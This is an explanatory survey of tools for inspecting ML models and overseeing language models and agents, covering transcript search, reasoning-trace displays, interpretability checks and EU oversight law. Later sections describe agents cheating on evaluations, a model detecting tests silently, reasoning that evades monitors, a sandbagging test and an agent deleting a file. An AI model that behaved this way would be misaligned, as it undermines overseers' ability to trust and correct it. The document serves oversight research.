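A repaired model may fail again after its next update. For *Zeno* (2023), Cabrera, Fu and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners, all of whom updated their models repeatedly. Ten built special test sets to check for known failures, but none of them used a standard framework, mostly because existing tools did not suit their data or models.

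Zeno works with many kinds of data. Engineers write short functions that run the model, measure its performance, alter the examples or calculate new properties of them. Colleagues who don't program can then filter the examples, save slices and compare versions of the model. They can also set a test, such as accuracy above 70% on quiet recordings, and Zeno marks the versions that fail.

Small slices make such tests unreliable. If a model's true accuracy is 75%, it will fail this test 38% of the time on a random slice of 20 recordings. With hundreds of slices, some will fail after every update even if the model is no worse.

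Cabrera and colleagues tried Zeno with four practitioners in sessions of about an hour. One was auditing a breast cancer classifier that was 80% accurate. The images came with little information for forming slices, so the participant added functions that measured properties such as brightness, and found that the classifier did much worse on dense tissue. The study didn't compare Zeno with another tool, and it was too short to test whether tracking versions over time helps.

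### Which tools remain available

Microsoft's Error Analysis has the clearest evidence of continued support. In June 2026, *Assess errors in machine learning models* still documented it as part of the Responsible AI dashboard in Microsoft's Azure cloud service. In November 2025, *Tools & Platforms*, a page from Google's People + AI Research group (PAIR), still listed the What-If Tool and the Language Interpretability Tool.

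The What-If Tool seems to be available but not very active. Ecosyste.ms, an index of software projects, recorded in May 2025 that the tool's code had last changed in September 2024. The Language Interpretability Tool now also handles images and tables, according to *lit by PAIR-code*, a page on the software index SourcePulse, which lists its current name as the Learning Interpretability Tool. Neither page shows how many engineers use the tools. For Manifold, CheckList, AdaTest and Zeno, the evidence of practical use comes from their original papers, so it doesn't show whether engineers still use them in 2026.

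### What came from where

The table lists the connections that the papers document, including shared authors.

| Tool | Connection to earlier interactive tools | Other acknowledged sources |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold | Cites ModelTracker, Prospector, ManiMatrix and EluciDebug | Research on visualising data |
| What-If Tool | Compares itself with ModelTracker and Prospector | Fairness research |
| Error Analysis | Horvitz also co-wrote the ManiMatrix paper | Research on system failures |
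| Language Interpretability Tool | Shares authors with the What-If Tool and includes LIME | Research on language models |
| CheckList | Shares three authors with LIME | Software testing |
| AdaTest | Cites structured labelling | Software testing |
| Zeno | Perer also co-wrote the Prospector paper | Software testing |

The early systems' clearest contribution is letting users inspect individual examples next to performance summaries. The papers on Manifold and the What-If Tool both cite ModelTracker for this kind of display. Wexler and colleagues, who developed the What-If Tool, also relate their users' needs to the difficulties that Patel and colleagues described in 2008.

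Model-independent design has at least two origins. The What-If Tool follows Prospector in using only a model's inputs and outputs, while CheckList takes the same principle from software testing, where engineers check what a program does without reading its code. Most early interfaces had no stated expectations that developers could recheck on every new version. Those also came from software testing. The practice of comparing error rates and thresholds across groups of people came from fairness research.

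Later tools give immediate feedback in a more limited form. When an engineer edits an example in the What-If Tool, the prediction changes at once, but the model stays the same. In Crayons and EluciDebug, a person's correction changed the model within seconds. AdaTest comes closest to that cycle among the later tools, but it retrains the model only after a whole batch of tests. Crayons and EluciDebug also let people build or correct a classifier without programming, whereas most of the later tools need an engineer to connect the model before anyone else can inspect it.

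## How do people use such tools to oversee language models and agents?

Mistakes are harder to count in a language model than in a junk filter, which gives each message one of two labels. A language model writes whole passages, and many different answers to the same request may be good. People also disagree about what counts as a fault, and nobody can fill in a confusion matrix without agreed labels. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Sarah Schwettmann of Transluce, a non-profit lab that builds tools for studying AI systems, points out that even humans find it hard to agree on a definition of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

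Length is another obstacle to oversight. Many language models now work as agents, which act over many steps by running code, searching the web or using other tools. The record of one run, called a transcript, can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), according to Transluce's overview *Analyzing long agent transcripts docent*. A transcript of 300,000 tokens would take 15 hours to read at 250 words a minute, assuming about three-quarters of a word per token. The steps also depend on one another. If an agent misreads a file at step 5, step 50 may be a sensible response to the wrong information, and a person who checks only step 50 will miss the error.

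The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is functioning as intended. The evidence may be the text a model writes, the record of an agent's actions, or the activity inside the network.

### Dividing a reasoning trace into chapters

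Many language models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) built *RETRACE* to display these reasoning traces. It splits a trace from the model DeepSeek-R1 into numbered steps at each line break. A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sorts consecutive steps into four phases: defining the problem, reaching a first solution, checking and refining it, and giving the final answer. It also divides the phases into smaller parts, such as "try alternative", and summarises each one. Users can open any part to read the original text. One view shows the phases as blocks that fill the screen, and the other arranges them along a timeline, where longer phases take up more space.

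Eighteen people each used both views and the plain text, with a different problem each time. The problems tested arithmetic, reading comprehension and logic.

| Result | Plain text | Blocks | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of summary of the model's strategy, out of 2 (median) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Error in estimating the share of steps spent on checking, in percentage points (median) | 14.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
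| People who found the step where the model became confident | 11 | 13 | 8 |
| People who judged the final answer correctly | 17 | 17 | 16 |
| Ease of the task, out of 7 (median) | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The largest difference was in estimating the share of checking, which is also the least surprising result because both views displayed that share. Participants may have written better summaries partly because ReTrace gave them Gemini's summaries to draw on. The views didn't make them faster or better at judging the answer, but the problems were so easy that nearly everyone judged it correctly with plain text. Seventeen of the 18 participants still preferred one of the views.

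The views did help people notice what the model had used its reasoning steps for. Checking made up 65% of the steps in the arithmetic trace and 88% in the reading trace, and one participant observed that the model had already solved all three problems by the end of the second phase. But the researchers did not plant errors in the reasoning, so the study was not a fair test of whether the views help people find faults. They also do not claim that a trace accurately describes the computation behind the answer. If it does not, a clearer display could make a misleading account more convincing.

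### Searching thousands of transcripts

ReTrace displays one trace at a time, but an agent's developers may have thousands of runs to examine. *Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents Transluce's tool for this task. Docent uses language models to summarise, search and group agent transcripts.

In an example from Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, part of the tool's documentation, the user asks whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist and, if so, which files and why. A language model answers this question for each transcript separately. A second step groups the answers by root cause. The groups resemble slices, except that the user defines the behaviour in ordinary words and a model decides which transcripts show it.

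*Introducing Docent* reports an early finding about InterCode, a benchmark in which an agent solves tasks by running code. Docent identified software packages that the agent had tried to use but that were missing from the test environment. Adding them raised the success rate of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, from 68.6% to 78%, so the original score had partly measured a fault in the test. This is stronger evidence that Docent is useful than a user's approval would be, because repairing the fault changed the result, but it cannot show how many other faults Docent missed.

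Government evaluators have also built such tools. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used AI to search transcripts for cases where agents cheated on its tests, so that it could fix the tests.

Vague questions can produce inconsistent answers, so Docent helps users turn a word such as "cheating" into a rubric, a detailed procedure that a language model judge can follow. According to Transluce, users can also record their own judgements of particular runs. They may need to recheck those judgements, since people's criteria often shift as they read more outputs.

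With a fixed rubric, the judge is a classifier that labels each transcript "cheating" or "not cheating". A person can label a sample of the transcripts and build a confusion matrix for the judge. Suppose an agent cheated in 20 of 1,000 runs, and the judge flags 90% of those runs and 5% of the honest ones.

| Actual behaviour | Judge flags the run | Judge passes the run |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating (20) | 18 | 2 |
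| Honest (980) | 49 | 931 |

Only 18 of the 67 flagged runs involve cheating, so a person who accepts the judge's verdicts will greatly overestimate the problem. Reading all 67 corrects this overestimate but doesn't reveal the two cheating runs that the judge missed. A random sample of 100 runs that the judge passed would have about an 80% chance of containing neither. If a single missed case could do serious harm, it makes sense to lower the threshold for flagging and accept more false alarms. A mailbox owner might instead raise a junk filter's threshold, because losing normal mail is the more harmful error there.

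### Checking descriptions of what is inside a model

Reading transcripts is a black-box method, but other tools let people look inside the model. Each layer of a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks each activation down into a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. These features are patterns inside the language model, unlike the input features that a junk filter uses. Ideally, each one responds to a single concept, such as mathematics or misspelled words.

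A commonly used autoencoder extracts 16,384 such features from one layer of the model Gemma-2-9b, too many for people to describe by hand. Researchers therefore have language models both write and score the descriptions, so a mistake the models share may go unnoticed. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) involves people in this process. For each feature, it shows passages that activate the feature, descriptions by three language models, and scores for how well each description separates passages that activate the feature from those that don't.

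DECODE also measures how far the three descriptions agree. It splits them into phrases and groups phrases with similar meanings. If a description has *n* phrases, each gets a weight of 1/*n*, so a long description counts no more than a short one. The score for agreement is

agreement = (1/3) Σ over groups [(*m* − 1)/2 · total weight of the phrases in the group]

where *m* is the number of models that contributed to the group. Suppose one model writes "missing items", another writes "absence", and the third writes "missing things" and "legal text". The group about absence includes all three models and has a total weight of 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. The phrase "legal text" comes from one model only and adds nothing. The agreement is 2.5/3, or 0.83. High agreement can't guarantee that a description is right, because the three models may share a bias.

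An expert uses this evidence to decide whether a feature is well explained and, if not, what has gone wrong. The description may miss a pattern in spelling or form, or one in topic or tone. The feature may respond to unrelated passages, which DECODE calls noisy activation. Two features may divide one concept arbitrarily. For example, one feature responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which had its own feature. Each description was accurate, so the expert could see the problem only by comparing the two features.

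After the first few labels, DECODE trains a classifier on the expert's judgements and retrains it with each new label. It first suggests typical features to label, then features near the classifier's boundary, and finally features that the classifier labels confidently but two other kinds of classifier label differently. This last step can expose some of the confident mistakes that uncertainty sampling misses. When the expert is satisfied, the classifier labels the remaining features.

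Three researchers with experience in interpretability each spent about two hours on this task and gave 138 to 168 labels. Kim and colleagues tested the results on the 233 features that had a final label given by hand by at least one expert. One of the paper's authors decided the correct labels after consulting a language model's reasons for its own. The table gives the macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five categories.

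| Source of the labels | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Automatic scores with fixed thresholds | 0.36 |
| One expert, all labels | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| One expert, labels given by hand | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| One expert, labels spread by the classifier | 0.23 to 0.29 |
| All three experts combined | 0.62 |

The experts' own labels were much better than the ones the classifiers derived from them. Kim and colleagues recommend combining several experts, but the improvement to 0.62 depends heavily on the choice of test features. At least one expert had labelled every test feature, so combining all three experts replaced every classifier label with a human one. The combined labels were no better than each expert's own hand labels, and the result is weak evidence about the other 16,151 features. Those may be easier for the classifiers, because DECODE steered the experts towards difficult cases by design.

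The experts' sessions correctly identified 67% to 87% of the noisy features, compared with 10% for the automatic scores, which wrongly rated most of these features well explained. All three experts also concluded that noisy activation was the most common failure, affecting between 7,123 and 7,613 features. If so, a better autoencoder would help more than better descriptions. But their estimates for rarer failures varied widely. One expert's session ended with 70 features whose descriptions missed a pattern of form, and another's with 1,187. The classifiers extrapolated these totals from three and six hand-labelled features.

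The order in which people looked at the evidence also mattered. One expert read the models' descriptions before the passages. When a feature was described as "missing", this expert searched the passages for that idea, found few matches and rejected the description. On a closer look, the expert saw that the passages expressed the idea in other words, such as "citation omitted", and reversed the decision. The same thing happened with two more features. Kim and colleagues recommend that such tools show the passages first, so that people form their own view before they see a model's.

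### Translating internal activity into text

Instead of describing features one at a time, a tool can translate a whole activation into a passage of text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model to do this together. One turns an activation *h* into a description, and the other uses only the description to produce an estimate *ĥ* of the original activation:

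*h* → description → *ĥ*

Training rewards the pair when *ĥ* is close to *h*, so the description has to carry information about the activation. But training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand. In principle, the two copies could give a phrase a meaning that only they share, which would help the reconstruction but mislead a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions grew more informative during training in all three models they tested, and they checked their main findings with other methods.

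Anthropic, the AI company where the method's developers work, used the method to audit its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In some cases, the descriptions indicated that the model had detected that it was being tested, although its written output did not mention this. This matters for oversight because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. On a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with access to the descriptions did better than those without.

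The Jacobian lens gives a more limited translation, reading out concepts that a model represents in its intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that groups similar activations and discards the groups that give poor results. They offer an interactive demonstration online but ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

Anthropic has since made such tools a priority. In December, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explained that its interpretability team had turned from seeking a complete account of how networks work to research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may become less effective as models do more of their thinking internally. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems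 without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Lindsey writes that this concern makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activations directly. Training does not reward a translation for being true, so a person can use one as a lead to investigate, but a reassuring one does not prove that nothing is wrong.

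### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. It can apply to a system built on a language model if the system serves such a purpose, but it does not cover every language model.

Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, and the Act explicitly includes "appropriate human-machine interface tools". The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which it operates. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible for oversight must be able to:

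- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

For some systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, at least two competent people must also separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

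The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date of these rules for most high-risk systems. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products with their own EU safety rules. Under those dates, Article 14 does not yet apply.

The law does not prescribe a particular display, and none of the tools described here would be enough to comply with it. ReTrace and Docent examine records a model has already produced, but Article 14 also requires that someone be able to step in during use. Felder and colleagues hope that later versions of ReTrace will show reasoning as it happens, so users can catch an unproductive approach early.

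It's also unclear how much it helps people to know about automation bias. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' study, a warning about one particular apartment led people to correct the model more, but in Adebayo and colleagues' study, a general warning about misleading clues did not make people who saw heat maps more likely to reject a faulty classifier. An interface that shows staff which case to doubt and why may therefore help more than training them to remember that machines make mistakes.

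The oversight tools can themselves cause automation bias. ReTrace uses a language model to summarise another model's reasoning, and Docent uses one to decide which transcripts deserve attention. People who trust the tools' output too much may overlook a fault even if they are properly suspicious of the system they oversee. Links to the original text help only if people follow them.

### What carries over from the classifier tools

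ReTrace, by Felder and colleagues, cites the paper on EluciDebug, one of the early systems, as evidence that showing people a system's reasons can improve their mental models and help them find errors. However, ReTrace users can only read the reasons, whereas EluciDebug users could also correct them to change the predictions.

In DECODE, as in Crayons and CueFlik, a person labels a few examples, sees a classifier's predictions and then labels more. DECODE also charts how many predictions change after each round of training, much as ModelTracker's arcs mark the examples that have changed. Kim and colleagues do not cite any of these three systems, and trace their method to later research on visual interactive labelling, which combines examples chosen by an algorithm with examples chosen by the user. Docent's groups of similar failures resemble the groups in error analysis tools, but this does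 not show that one inspired the other.

The practice of changing one thing and watching the result carries over well, though it takes more work. A classifier usually gives the same score each time it receives the same input, whereas a language model's answers can vary from run to run. Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, sets out a plan for an AI assistant that would turn questions about a model into programs that people can run. In one example, the question is whether a model sandbags, which means performing below its ability when someone is evaluating it. The program generates 20 tasks and gives each to the model twice, once with a line at the top announcing a safety evaluation. A judge model rates the skill of each answer from 0 to 10, and the program then calculates

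gap = average rating without the line − average rating with the line

A gap of more than 1.5 counts as sandbagging, so averages of 7.8 and 5.9 would qualify. The test is like raising a patient's glucose in Prospector, except that it compares averages over many tasks instead of single scores. Anyone can check the gap by rerunning the program, but checking the judge's ratings also requires reading some of the answers. The assistant itself is still a research plan.

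Of these tools' uses, direct steering is the least transferable to language models and agents. In DECODE, the expert's labels change only a small classifier that sorts descriptions, leaving Gemma and the autoencoder unchanged. Docent's users can repair a test environment or revise an agent's instructions, but changing the language model itself usually requires further training by its developer.

The right answer is also harder to recognise than it was with Crayons. An overseer who reads that an agent deleted a file "to free up space" may need to check the disk, the instructions and the later steps to find out whether that was the reason and whether the agent had permission. A good display can bring this evidence together, but someone still has to examine it.
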